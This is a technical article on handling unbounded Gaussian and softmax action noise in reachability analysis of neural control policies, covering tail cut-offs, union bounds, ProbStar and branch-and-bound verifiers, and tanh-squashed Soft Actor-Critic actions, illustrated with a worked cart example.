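# Handling unbounded Gaussian and softmax action distributions in reachability analysis of neural policies

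## Random actions and what reachability analysis needs from them

A neural policy is a neural network that controls a system. At each time step it receives the system's state, such as a robot's position and speed, and produces an action, such as a motor command. Engineers usually train these networks by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that earn reward become more likely. Many of the resulting policies are stochastic, meaning they map each state to a probability distribution over actions and draw an action from it, so two runs from the same starting state can end differently.

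Reachability analysis is a family of methods for proving that a controlled system avoids unsafe states. For each time step, it computes a reachable set, which is guaranteed to contain every state the system can be in at that step. The engineer then compares this set with the unsafe states. Most of these methods assume a deterministic controller and bounded disturbances. Stochastic policies fit these assumptions poorly, because the Gaussian usually used for continuous actions has positive density everywhere, and the softmax usually used for a finite list of actions gives every action on the list positive probability.

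### Propagating a set through the loop

The policy and the system it controls, which engineers call the plant, form a closed loop: the state determines the action, and the action helps determine the next state. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one step of such a loop in a form equivalent to

x' = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + w)·δ

Here F describes the plant's motion without control, u(x) is the network's output, the matrix B maps that output to its effect on the state, δ is the time step, and w is a disturbance that may take any value in a fixed set W. The analysis starts with a set X₀ of possible initial states. X₁ contains every x' that some x in X₀ and some w in W can produce, X₂ is obtained from X₁ in the same way, and the sequence of these sets is the reach tube.

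For a nonlinear plant and a neural network, computing these sets exactly is generally intractable. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the usual alternative, which is to compute a somewhat larger set that is easier to obtain and certain to contain the exact one, then start the next step from that larger set. The surplus can grow because each step begins from some states that the system cannot be in. If no set in the tube overlaps the unsafe states, the system is safe. An overlap doesn't prove the system unsafe, because it may lie entirely in the surplus, so Akinwande and colleagues label that outcome "inconclusive".

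Reachability analysis can also work backward, from the unsafe states to all the states that could lead to them. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes both directions and identifies the reliance on highly accurate, deterministic models as a basic limit of set propagation. Within that limit, the tools have become quite capable. Akinwande and colleagues' tool produced results on 10 of 12 standard benchmark problems and certified a six-dimensional one over 50 steps in half a second. None of the six tools they compared handled the 12-dimensional quadrotor.

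### Gaussian and softmax policies

For a Gaussian policy the network supplies a mean action μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), though σ is often a single learned constant. The action is

u = μ(x) + σ(x)·ε

where ε is standard normal noise, drawn afresh at every step. An action with several components usually has a separate ε for each. Heess, Wayne and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Continuous Control Policies by Stochastic Value Gradients*, used this way of writing a Gaussian, which they call re-parameterization, to compute training gradients through random actions.

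The same rewriting is useful for verification because it turns a stochastic policy into a deterministic function of x and a random input ε, whose distribution depends on neither the state nor the network. If σ is constant, the term B·σ·ε enters the step equation in the same place as the disturbance w. If σ varies with the state, the tool has to bound the product of σ(x) and ε, which loses some precision, but the method is otherwise the same. In both cases, the analysis still needs a bounded set for ε.

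A softmax policy chooses from a finite list of actions. The network gives each action a a score ℓ_a(x), its logit, and the policy picks a with probability

π(a | x) = exp(ℓ_a(x)) / Σ_b exp(ℓ_b(x))

A softmax policy can also be written with separate noise. Each action gets a slice of the interval from 0 to 1 as wide as its probability, and the policy takes the action whose slice contains a uniform random number. Unlike Gaussian noise, this noise is bounded, but that doesn't rule out any action, because an exponential is never zero and so every slice has some width.

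The trouble in both cases comes from the distribution's support, which is the set of values a random variable can take. A Gaussian's support is the whole real line, and a softmax's is the complete list of actions.

### The cart example

A very small system is enough to put numbers on the problem. A cart moves along a line, and x is its position relative to a target at 0. At each step the policy chooses a velocity u, and the cart moves to x' = x + 0.1u. The mean action is −x, which steers the cart back toward the target, and Gaussian noise comes on top:

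u = −x + σε, with σ either 0.1 or 0.5

The cart starts within 0.1 of the target and runs for 20 steps. It fails if it is more than 1 away from the target at any step (|x| > 1).

The motor accepts only commands between −1 and 1. With σ = 0.1 this limit hardly matters, since near the start a command falls outside the range only if the noise is about nine standard deviations or more, but with σ = 0.5 roughly one command in twenty falls outside. An analysis may leave noise values out of its sets as long as their total probability over all 20 steps is at most 0.001, the tail budget.

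Substituting the policy into the plant gives x' = 0.9x + 0.1σε. This system is linear, so its exact behavior can be calculated by hand (ignoring the motor's limits for now). Without noise, the starting interval of ±0.1 shrinks by a tenth at each step and is about ±0.012 after 20 steps. With noise, the position after t steps has a standard deviation of 0.1σ·√((1 − 0.81ᵗ)/0.19) around its noise-free value. At step 20, this is 0.023 for the smaller σ and 0.114 for the larger. Even with the larger σ, the unsafe region is more than eight standard deviations away at every step, and the probability of entering it at any time during the run is below 10⁻¹⁶, so the cart is safe by any practical standard.

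### Counting every possible outcome

If ε ranges over its whole support, the reachable set of the cart after one step is the entire line, whether σ is 0.5, 0.1 or 0.000001. This set overlaps the unsafe region, so the proof fails. A better tool would not help, because the cart can actually reach the unsafe region. With σ = 0.1, a cart that starts at 0.1 ends up beyond 1 after one step if ε exceeds 91, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸⁰⁰.

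A motor with limited strength keeps the reachable set bounded. But the set then contains every state that any controller could reach with the same motor, so the motor's strength determines its size, regardless of what the policy has learned.

Softmax policies have the same problem. If there are two actions and the good one's logit is 10 higher in every state, the policy picks the bad one with probability of about 0.000045. The probability of picking it 20 times in a row is about 10⁻⁸⁷, but the reachable set still includes the state that those 20 choices lead to.

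Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, measured the effect of how actions are chosen on policies for three small games with finitely many states. They built three models of each game: one in which the policy always takes its most probable action, one in which it samples, and one with no policy, where every available action is allowed. The third model gives only the maximum or minimum of each probability over all possible ways of playing.

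| Game and event | States: most probable action | States: sampled | States: no policy | Probability: most probable action | Probability: sampled | Probability: no policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, reaching the goal | 123 | 496 | 496 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Crazy Climber, ever colliding | 8,192 | 40,960 | 40,960 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Avoidance, colliding within 100 steps | 625 | 15,625 | 15,625 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.0 |

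In all three games, the sampled policy reaches exactly as many states as the game without a policy, so training does not change the reachable set. In Freeway and Avoidance, however, the probabilities clearly differ from the no-policy values, so training still affects how often the policy visits each state.

### Whether it can fail and how probably

Whether a policy can fail depends only on the support of its action distribution, which for a Gaussian or softmax policy includes every available action. Such a policy can therefore fail whenever some sequence of available actions leads to an unsafe state. Most systems of interest have such a sequence, so the question worth asking here is how likely the policy is to fail, which depends on the whole distribution.

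Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give it a precise form for policies with finitely many actions. Let P_k(x) be the failure probability from state x, meaning the probability that the system enters an unsafe state within k steps. It is 1 if x is already unsafe, and 0 if x is safe and no steps remain. Otherwise

P_k(x) = Σ_a π(a | x) · P_{k−1}(x'_a)

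where x'_a is the state that action a leads to. The verification problem is to show that P_k(x) stays below a chosen threshold for every possible starting state. For a Gaussian policy an integral over ε takes the place of the sum.

Without the limit of k steps in this definition, a collision would be certain in any finite model where one remains possible from every state the policy visits, however rare the bad action is. The Crazy Climber property has no deadline, which is probably why the sampled policy scores 1.0 there. The cart would also leave the safe region eventually.

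Exact failure probabilities are as hard to compute as exact reachable sets, so verifiers compute upper bounds instead. The computed set and the probability bound can each be too pessimistic, and it helps to consider them separately. Inflation is the amount by which either one exceeds the true set or probability.

Computed reachable sets can be too wide even without noise. With σ = 0, a crude tool that bounds the cart's x and u separately loses the fact that u is always −x, so it widens the interval by a tenth at each step instead of shrinking it by a tenth. After 20 steps it reports ±0.67 instead of ±0.012, which is about 55 times too wide but still below the limit of 1. At step 25 the interval would cross that limit, and the tool would return "inconclusive" for a cart that is almost at rest on its target. Using x' = 0.9x + 0.1σε from the start removes this error and leaves only the looseness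 from handling the noise.

Inflation affects a probability bound differently, because an inflated bound is still useful if it is no higher than the failure rate an engineer can accept. If an analysis certifies that the cart with σ = 0.5 fails with a probability of at most 0.001, the bound is at least 13 orders of magnitude too high. It is still enough for an engineer who can accept one failure in a thousand runs, but not for one who can accept only one in a million.

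Overestimating the reachable set can also loosen the bound on failure probability. Once the inflated set touches the unsafe region, a method that counts the whole set as failed has to add all of the set's probability to the bound. The remedies differ in whether they make the set or the probability more conservative. Squashing actions with tanh or clipping them to the motor's range keeps the set bounded, though often large, and adds nothing to the probability. A union bound, which sums the probabilities of the ignored tails, makes the probability more conservative. So do the intervals of an interval Markov decision process, a finite model that specifies its transition probabilities only as ranges.

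### Why not verify the mean action?

One obvious way around this is to drop the noise and verify only μ(x), or the most probable action of a softmax. Existing tools then apply unchanged. Much of the literature does something close to this. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 18 papers, describes networks that output a distribution over actions and agents that always take the most probable one.

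The shortcut is correct if the deployed system really works that way, and quite a few do. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi et al., 2024) describes learning a stochastic policy and deploying only its deterministic version as common practice, on the grounds that stochastic controllers lack robustness, safety and traceability. A follow-up, *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani et al., 2025), gives conditions under which training with noise and then switching it off leads to the best deterministic policy, even under constraints. *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks*, part of the documentation for the widely used software library Stable-Baselines3, recommends trying the deterministic setting when evaluating policies that are stochastic by default, because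 it frequently performs better.

Recent robot experiments support this. Yi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control*, train policies that turn Gaussian noise into an action through several network evaluations, and set the noise to zero at deployment. The return averaged over 100 simulated runs of a two-and-a-half-minute dance was 45.1 without noise and 34.7 with it, using five evaluations per action. Before fine-tuning, one manipulation policy succeeded 71% of the time without noise and 10% with it.

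Those gaps are also why a proof about the noise-free policy does not apply to the sampled policy, which is a different controller. On the cart, a mean-action analysis yields the same shrinking interval whatever σ is, even at σ = 50, where the sampled cart would leave the safe region on the first step about 84% of the time (again ignoring the motor's limits). In Crazy Climber, a case from practice, the most-probable-action model gives a collision probability of 0.0, while the sampled policy's is 1.0.

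The matter depends on whether the policy still samples its actions in use, and there are decent reasons for it to do so. One is that the agent may lack information. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) gives an example with two actions and three states that the agent cannot tell apart. If the agent must follow the same rule at every step, it does better by taking the second action with a probability of about 0.39 than by always taking the same action. An agent that could count its steps would not need the randomness. Bacci and Parker add that random actions are useful in adversarial settings, where an opponent could exploit a predictable choice, and for breaking symmetries and balancing several objectives. A contributor to the Ray forum thread *Deploying a learned policy under "explore=False / True"* says that when the best policy is stochastic, making it deterministic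 degrades it.

Sampling can also make up for a policy that is not yet good. In the *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026), a robot policy samples eight random action sequences and a second network selects the most promising one. At the earliest of three training stages, this cut the average number of attempts from 8.5 to 4.9. It made results worse at the two later stages, which fits the advice to switch noise off once a policy has nearly converged.

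Random actions are probably hardest to avoid during training. A policy that learns on a physical machine has to explore, and while it explores, the machine executes its sampled actions.

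## Cutting off Gaussian tails and adding their mass to the failure probability

The simplest way to analyze a policy that keeps sampling is to pick a cut-off z and compute the reachable sets as if the noise always stayed within z standard deviations of its mean. The analyst then adds the probability that it falls outside this range to the failure probability. The policy still samples from the full Gaussian, since the truncation is only an assumption in the analysis. Tools built for bounded disturbances work without modification because each ε is now treated as an unknown number between −z and z.

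### The bound and its proof

Let p be the tail mass of one step, meaning the probability that |ε| exceeds z. For standard normal noise

p = 2·(1 − Φ(z))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value is at most z. This gives p = 0.0027 at z = 3 and p = 0.00000057 at z = 5. Suppose a tool has computed a reach tube for T steps with every ε between −z and z, and no set in the tube touches the unsafe states. Then the policy with its full Gaussian noise satisfies

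P(failure within T steps) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ ≤ T·p

If all T noise values stay within the cut-off, the tube covers the run, so the run is safe. A run can therefore fail only if at least one noise value exceeds the cut-off. The draws are independent, so all of them stay inside with probability (1 − p)ᵀ, and at least one falls outside with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ. The simpler expression T·p is the union bound, the sum of the tail masses of all T steps.

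The two expressions are nearly equal when p is small. With p = 0.00005 and T = 20, they are 0.0009995 and 0.001. The union bound T·p doesn't require independence, so it also holds for exploration schemes whose noise is correlated across steps, as long as each step's noise is standard normal on its own.

The bound counts every run with at least one large noise value as a failure, although most such runs do not fail. It also gets looser as the horizon grows if z stays fixed. At p = 0.00005 per step, the union bound reaches 1 after 20,000 steps and gives no information, so the analyst has to account for the horizon when choosing z.

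### Choosing the cut-off

An action with d components has d separate noise values at each step, which makes T·d values over the whole run. The usual choice is to keep every one of them between −z and z, so that the noise at each step lies in a box. If δ is the tail budget for the run and each value gets an equal share of it, then

z = Φ⁻¹(1 − δ/(2Td))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Gaussian tails shrink so fast that z never has to exceed √(2·ln(Td/δ)), which means it grows only like the square root of a logarithm. Take a robot with six motors that runs for 1,000 steps on a budget of 0.001. The exact cut-off is 5.23, and the square-root formula gives 5.59. A run a thousand times as long, or a budget a thousand times as small, raises the exact value only to 6.39.

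This slow growth also means that dividing the budget unevenly gains little. A larger share allows a smaller z, so the noise values that widen the tube most should get more of the budget. In the cart example these are the late ones, because the policy has less time to correct them. The best uneven split makes the cart's interval at step 20 only about 1% narrower than equal shares do.

The shape of the noise region matters more. The analyst can bound the whole noise vector with a ball instead of a box. The squared length of that vector follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, and for the six-motor robot the ball needs a radius of 6.19. If only one motor affects some part of the state, the box gives a tighter worst case, 5.23 against 6.19. If all six motors push the same part of the state equally hard, the box allows a combined noise of 31.4, because all six can be at their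 limit at once, while the ball allows only 15.2. However, many reachability tools work with boxes or other flat-sided sets and would have to enclose the ball in one of those.

### The cart example

The cart has one noise value per step, 20 steps and a budget of 0.001. Each step can therefore have a tail mass of 0.00005, and z is 4.06. Applying x' = 0.9x + 0.1σε to an interval of radius r, with ε at its limit, turns the radius into 0.9r + 0.1σz. Starting from 0.1, the radius after t steps is

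r_t = 0.1·0.9ᵗ + σz·(1 − 0.9ᵗ)

At step 20 this is 0.37 for σ = 0.1 and 1.79 for σ = 0.5, still ignoring the motor's limits. With the smaller noise, the proof succeeds, so the cart fails with a probability of at most 0.001. With the larger noise, the proof fails because the tube touches the unsafe region at step 6, although the true failure probability is below 10⁻¹⁶.

A different cut-off moves the pessimism between the set and the probability:

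| Cut-off z | Tail mass over 20 steps | Radius at step 20, σ = 0.1 | Radius at step 20, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.053 | 0.28 | 1.33 |
| 4.06 | 0.001 | 0.37 | 1.79 |
| 5 | 0.000011 | 0.45 | 2.21 |
| 6 | 0.00000004 | 0.54 | 2.65 |

For σ = 0.1, the cut-off z can rise to about 11.2 before the tube reaches the unsafe region, which gives a bound of around 5·10⁻²⁸ on the failure probability. For σ = 0.5, the tube stays safe only if z is below about 2.25, so the best bound the method can give is 0.39, which is too weak for nearly any use.

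The reason is that the set computation lets every step's noise be extreme in the same direction. The noise part of the position at step 20 is

0.1σ·(ε₂₀ + 0.9·ε₁₉ + 0.81·ε₁₈ + … + 0.9¹⁹·ε₁)

where ε₁ is the first step's noise and ε₂₀ the last one's. The edge of the tube corresponds to all 20 values being exactly z, so their weights simply add up, to 8.78. Independent noise values partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the sum in brackets is only 2.28. The edge therefore lies more than 15 standard deviations from the noise-free position, and the probability that the cart is beyond it at step 20 is below 10⁻⁵⁴. The analysis has set aside 0.001 for the tails and still covers positions that the cart will practically never reach.

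Cutting off each noise value separately gives a looser bound when the system corrects itself less strongly. For the cart, the ratio of the summed weights to the standard deviation can't exceed 4.4 however long it runs, because the effect of old noise fades. Without this correction, the ratio after T steps would be √T, or about 32 after 1,000 steps. Concentration bounds avoid most of this looseness by limiting the accumulated noise instead of each value.

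### When σ depends on the state

Many policies are more random in some states than in others. The probability argument still holds because it concerns only ε, which has the same distribution in every state. If the cutoff were a fixed deviation, say 0.5 units of velocity, instead of z standard deviations, the tail mass would depend on the state, and no single p would apply to the whole run.

The reachable sets depend on how σ(x) varies with the state. To cover every action that remains after the tails are cut, the tool needs an upper bound on σ(x) over the current set at each step, and must allow noise of up to z times that bound on either side of the mean action. A single state with a large σ can therefore widen the result for the entire set. The bound can also be loose. Networks often output log σ, and overestimating log σ by 0.7 roughly doubles the bound on σ.

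If σ rises with distance from the target, there is also a feedback effect, because a wider interval includes states with more noise. Suppose the cart's σ were 0.1 at the target and 0.5 at the edge of the safe region, with σ(x) = 0.1 + 0.4|x|. With z = 4.06, each step turns a radius r into about 1.06r + 0.04, so the interval now grows at every step and the tube reaches the unsafe region at step 14. Splitting the set into smaller pieces wouldn't help, because a cart with bounded noise really could follow this path if it got the largest allowed push at every step.

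### Rescaling and the lost mass

After the tails are cut off, the rest of the Gaussian has total probability 1 − p. Dividing by 1 − p turns it into a proper distribution, but one that describes a different policy, which samples from a truncated Gaussian and has no tail mass to add to the failure probability. If the actual policy samples from the full Gaussian, an analysis that uses the normalized distribution leaves the tail mass p out of the failure probability.

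For the cart with σ = 50, cutting the noise at z = 0.01 gives a radius of 0.45 at step 20, which is safe. Rescaling the truncated distribution then gives a failure probability of zero, even though the cart leaves the safe region on the first step about 84% of the time. Adding the tail mass to the failure probability instead contributes 0.992 per step and practically 1 over the whole run, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee of safety.

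A coupling argument, which compares two random processes by running them on shared random numbers, bounds the difference between the two policies' failure probabilities. Suppose two carts start at the same point, one with full Gaussian noise and the other with truncated noise. At each step, a value is drawn from the full Gaussian. If it lies within the cut-off, both carts use it. If it lies outside, the first cart still uses it, while the second cart's value is redrawn until it falls inside. Each cart's noise then has the correct distribution, and the two carts move together until the first draw outside the cut-off. If each draw has probability p of falling outside, the probability of at least one such draw in T steps is 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ, so the carts' failure probabilities differ by at most that much.

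This makes a rescaled analysis usable. If a tool computes a failure probability of q for the truncated noise, then q + T·p is an upper bound on the failure probability under the full Gaussian. The earlier theorem is the case where the tube is safe, so q is zero.

### ProbStars and StarV

A plain tube shows only whether the unsafe region is within reach. Some newer methods also track how probable each part of a set is, so they must also account for the probability mass outside the set. One such method is the probabilistic star, or ProbStar, from 2023. *StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, describes the current (2025) version of the tool that implements it.

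Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, gives a compact definition. A ProbStar consists of all points

x = c + Vα with Cα ≤ b

where c is a center, V is a matrix, and α is a vector of Gaussian variables that must satisfy the linear constraints Cα ≤ b. Its probability is the Gaussian mass of the values of α that meet the constraints.

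To send a ProbStar through a layer, StarV first applies the layer's linear part, which changes only c and V. It then handles the ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. If a unit's input is positive in one part of the set and negative in another, StarV splits the set in two and adds the matching sign condition to the constraints of each part. The Gaussian distribution of α never changes. The final ProbStars cover regions of α that overlap at most on their boundaries, so their probabilities can be added. The probability of a violation is the total mass that remains after adding the unsafe condition to each ProbStar's constraints.

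A linear plant fits the same scheme because its next state is a linear function of the current state and the action. The current state and the action are both written in terms of the same α, and *NNV* (2020), which presents an earlier tool based on star sets, points out that this preserves the relationship between them. The crude tool in the cart example lost that relationship because it bounded x and u separately.

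Tran and colleagues tested StarV on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft that has become a standard benchmark. Each network has five inputs. In the exact mode the tool follows every set to the end. In the filtered mode it drops sets with a probability below 0.00001 along the way and allows for them in the upper bound. Some of the results were:

| Property and network | Mode | Output sets | Violation probability inside the input set | Violation probability over all inputs | Time |
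|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property 2, network 1-6 | exact | 376,352 | 0.0000091 | 0.0000091 to 0.0134 | 1,287 s |
| Property 2, network 1-6 | filtered | 4,874 | 0.0000039 to 0.054 | 0.0000039 to 0.067 | 228 s |
| Property 3, network 1-7 | exact | 500 | 0.9866 | 0.9866 to 1 | 7.5 s |
| Property 4, network 1-9 | exact | 471 | 0.9892 | 0.9892 to 1 | 7.2 s |

The table shows that StarV keeps the original Gaussian's probabilities after cutting off the tails, rather than rescaling them. For property 3, the input set and the violation both have probability 0.9866, so the network violates the property everywhere in the set. With rescaling, the violation probability would have been 1. For the upper bound over all inputs, StarV adds the remaining 0.0134, treating every input outside the set as a violation, as in the tail theorem.

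The added tail mass can be much larger than the failure probability itself. For property 2, it raises the upper bound from 0.0000091 to 0.0134, a factor of almost 1,500. The five independent Gaussians keep 0.9866 of their joint probability mass when each is cut at three standard deviations. Cutting at five standard deviations would reduce the added mass to about 0.000003, but the tool would have to analyze the network on a wider range of inputs, probably with more splits.

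StarV also handles closed loops. In an adaptive cruise control system with a linear plant, it computed a probability of 0.9512 that the car meets its specification, whether the run lasted 10, 20, 30 or 50 steps. The longest run took 29 seconds, compared with 357 for an older method that measures the margin by which a system meets its specification. The older method found a clear positive margin for the whole starting set, so the constant 0.9512 is most likely the probability of the starting set itself, with the missing 4.9% due to the tails rather than to controller failures. Four independent Gaussians cut at 2.5 standard deviations would keep the same 0.9512.

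The probabilities themselves may be inaccurate. For property 2, Tran and colleagues also drew 10 million random inputs and found about four violations, a rate of 0.0000004. A true probability of 0.0000091 would have produced around 90. The word "exact" seems to apply to the sets, while each set's mass is a numerical estimate of a Gaussian integral, and the total adds these estimates over 80,621 unsafe sets.

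A cruise control example in Tran's slides has a similar problem. The probability that two cars get too close within T steps and then stay too close for five more is about 0.019 for T = 20 and about 0.012 for T = 30. But anything that happens within 20 steps also happens within 30, so the second probability can't be lower unless the two runs started from different distributions.

### Adding action noise to a ProbStar

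Tran and colleagues built ProbStars for uncertain inputs, such as an imprecisely known starting position, and their benchmarks contain no random policies. The method can be extended to action noise as follows, though they did not test this extension. Each noise value ε₁, …, ε_T becomes an additional entry of α. If the mean action comes from a ReLU network, σ is constant and the plant is linear, then each state is still a linear function of α within each piece, and the rest of the method is unchanged. Each ε must be cut off so that the tool can determine which ReLU units can change sign, and the analyst adds the mass of the tails to the failure probability as usual.

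This construction works for the cart, where the plain tube failed. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the cart starts at 0.1, its worst starting point. A fixed point is easier to handle than the starting interval, which has no probabilities attached to it. The mean action is linear, so no set ever splits, and the position at step 20 is a single ProbStar with 20 noise variables. This set extends well beyond 1, but the mass of the unsafe parts, summed over all steps, is below 10⁻¹⁶. The bound is then 0.001 for the tails plus a negligible amount, which meets the budget. A larger cut-off now does no harm, since a wide set no longer prevents the proof, and at z = 9 the tails contribute only about 5·10⁻¹⁸.

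The construction would be much harder to apply to a realistic policy. The six-motor robot has 6,000 noise values over 1,000 steps, so each probability would be an integral over at least 6,000 dimensions. The network is also evaluated at each step, and each evaluation can split every existing set. If σ depends on the state, the product σ(x)·ε is no longer linear in α, and the sets are no longer exact. The construction is probably most useful for short runs and small networks.

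### Verifiers that return a guaranteed range

Other tools compute a lower and an upper bound on a probability, and the gap between the bounds is the probability mass they haven't decided. The PV algorithm in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) starts with the entire input space, which may be unbounded, and the trivial bounds 0 and 1. It repeatedly takes the most probable undecided boxes, bounds the network's output on each, and splits those that remain undecided. PV adds a box's mass to the lower bound if the property certainly holds on it, and subtracts the mass from the upper bound if the property certainly fails.

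PV does not need to cut off the tails. When a box extends to infinity, PV splits it at 1, then at 2, 4, 8 and so on. The unbounded remainder stays undecided until PV can decide it or its mass is too small to matter. Boetius and colleagues prove that, assuming exact arithmetic, the bounds are valid whenever the user stops the algorithm. They leave rounding errors in the probabilities to future extensions. On a robustness problem with the ACAS Xu networks, PV took 21 seconds on average, while an earlier tool took 33 minutes on faster hardware.

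In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut off the Gaussian's tails by starting from a large box that contains more than 99.999% of its mass. They never count the mass outside as safe or unsafe, so it is automatically included in the gap between the lower and upper probability bounds and needs no separate term. Their main improvement is to sample inputs, estimate where the network's output changes from safe to unsafe, and split the box along that boundary.

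On nine ACAS Xu networks, Li and colleagues obtained ranges 0.015 to 0.076 wide, compared with 0.046 to 0.120 for ProbStars. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the ranges were 0.08 to 0.65 wide. Nearly all of this width comes from boxes the tool couldn't decide, since the ignored tails add less than 0.00001. The narrowest range is 15 times as wide as the cart's whole tail budget.

Like ProbStars, these tools take random inputs to a single network. To apply them to a sampled policy, one could chain T copies of the policy and the plant into one deep network that takes all the noise values as inputs. The main obstacle would then be the number of inputs, because the number of boxes can grow exponentially with it. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on the signs of ReLU inputs instead of using boxes, much as StarV does, but with approximate bounds that take less computation.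 Its experiments test whether networks meet a specification with a probability of at least 95%. On the five-input ACAS Xu benchmark, the better version of the method answered 48% of these questions within two minutes, while PV answered 92%. On a benchmark with 30 inputs, the better version answered 99.8% and PV 41.5%.

With 20 noise inputs, the cart is closer to the second case. But the method's guarantee is weaker in practice. For unbounded inputs, Wang and Tsiotras bound the network only on a region that contains the input with probability 1 − δ. Their formulas for the probabilities have no term for the remaining δ, so a user would have to subtract it from the lower bound. They also estimate the probabilities by random sampling, because computing them exactly takes too long in high dimensions. The results therefore hold only with a certain statistical confidence, which exceeds 99.99% for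 nearly all the problems they tried.

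## Soft Actor-Critic: bounding actions with a tanh function

A policy can also have bounded actions by design, which removes the need to cut off tails in the analysis. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions, passes each Gaussian sample through the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which maps any real number to one between −1 and 1.

### How SAC samples an action

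Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, designed the algorithm to maximize reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the actions are. The policy draws a Gaussian value y and squashes it to get the action u:

y = μ(x) + σ(x)·ε, u = tanh(y)

Soft Actor-Critic applies tanh to each component of an action separately. For an actuator with a range other than −1 to 1, *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the usual extension, which multiplies tanh(y) by half the width of the range and adds the midpoint.

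Since tanh is continuous and always increasing, each action between −1 and 1 comes from exactly one value of y. The Gaussian gives every y positive density, so the support of the action is the whole open interval (−1, 1). Tanh approaches the end points but never reaches them. In single precision, however, tanh(y) rounds to exactly 1 once y exceeds about 9, so a careful verifier includes the end points, which has no real downside.

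SAC needs the density of the squashed action to compute the entropy bonus. The change-of-variables formula divides the Gaussian density at y by the slope of tanh there, which is 1 − tanh²(y), or 1 − u²:

π(u | x) = N(y; μ(x), σ(x)²) / (1 − u²), with y = tanh⁻¹(u)

Where tanh is flat, it squeezes a wide range of y into a narrow range of actions, so the density rises. At u = 0.9 the slope is 0.19, so the density is about five times the Gaussian's at the matching y. *Rethinking Soft Actor-Critic in High-Dimensional Action Spaces* (2024) describes this distortion as raising the density near ±1 and lowering it near 0. The claim about 0 is not quite right, since the slope there is 1 and the density does not change.

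The distortion moves the most probable action away from the squashed mean, tanh(μ). With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, tanh(μ) is 0.76 but the density peaks at about 0.90. The median of the squashed distribution is tanh(μ), because half the samples of y lie on each side of μ. Haarnoja and colleagues used tanh(μ) as the "mean action" for evaluation, and it generally gave a higher return than sampling.

### A bounded set with no tail charge

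If the policy keeps sampling, the verifier can let u take any value in [−1, 1]. This covers every possible value of ε, so there is no tail mass to add. If the reach tube avoids the unsafe states, the failure probability is zero.

For some plants this is enough. Suppose a spring pulled the cart back by a fifth of its distance from the target at each step, so that x' = 0.8x + 0.1u. An interval's radius would then go from r to 0.8r + 0.1 at each step. Starting from 0.1, it would never exceed 0.5, so the cart would always be safe, even with an untrained network.

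The actual cart has no spring. Each step can move it by up to 0.1 in either direction, so the radius after t steps is 0.1 + 0.1t. The tube enters the unsafe region at step 10 and has a radius of 2.1 at step 20, whatever σ is. The policy still steers toward the target, but this has no effect on the tube because the analysis allows every action in every state.

### Combining tanh with a cut-off

The analyst can recover the feedback by cutting off the noise at z standard deviations before the squashing. The tail-mass theorem applies as before because it concerns only ε. Since tanh is increasing, the remaining actions form the interval

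[tanh(μ(x) − z·σ(x)), tanh(μ(x) + z·σ(x))]

This is exact for a single state. With several action components, a box of noise values becomes a box of actions.

For the cart, let the mean before squashing be −x, so that u = tanh(−x + σε). The commands now respect the motor's limits automatically. The highest position that can follow from x is x + 0.1·tanh(−x + zσ), which increases with x, so the edge of the current interval determines the edge of the next one:

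r' = r + 0.1·tanh(zσ − r)

With z = 4.06 and a start of 0.1, the results compare as follows:

| Analysis | Bound on tail mass over 20 steps | Radius at step 20, σ = 0.1 | Radius at step 20, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with cut-off, motor limits ignored | 0.001 | 0.37 | 1.79 |
| tanh without cut-off | 0 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| tanh with cut-off | 0.001 | 0.37 | 1.60 |

With σ = 0.1, the cut-off turns a failed proof into a successful one. The values of y stay in the middle part of tanh, which is nearly a straight line, so the squashed cart behaves almost like the original. With σ = 0.5, using the entire tail budget only delays the tube's entry into the unsafe region from step 10 to step 11. Lowering z to about 2.3 would keep the tube safe, but the tail mass over the run would then be about 0.34, only slightly better than the 0.39 for the unsquashed cart. The true failure probability is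 still negligible.

The benefit of the cut-off depends on where the interval from μ − zσ to μ + zσ falls on the curve. The action intervals for a few cases, again with z = 4.06, are:

| Mean before tanh | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.39 to 0.39 | −0.97 to 0.97 | −1.00 to 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 to 0.72 | −0.91 to 0.99 | −1.00 to 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.75 to 1.00 | −0.78 to 1.00 |

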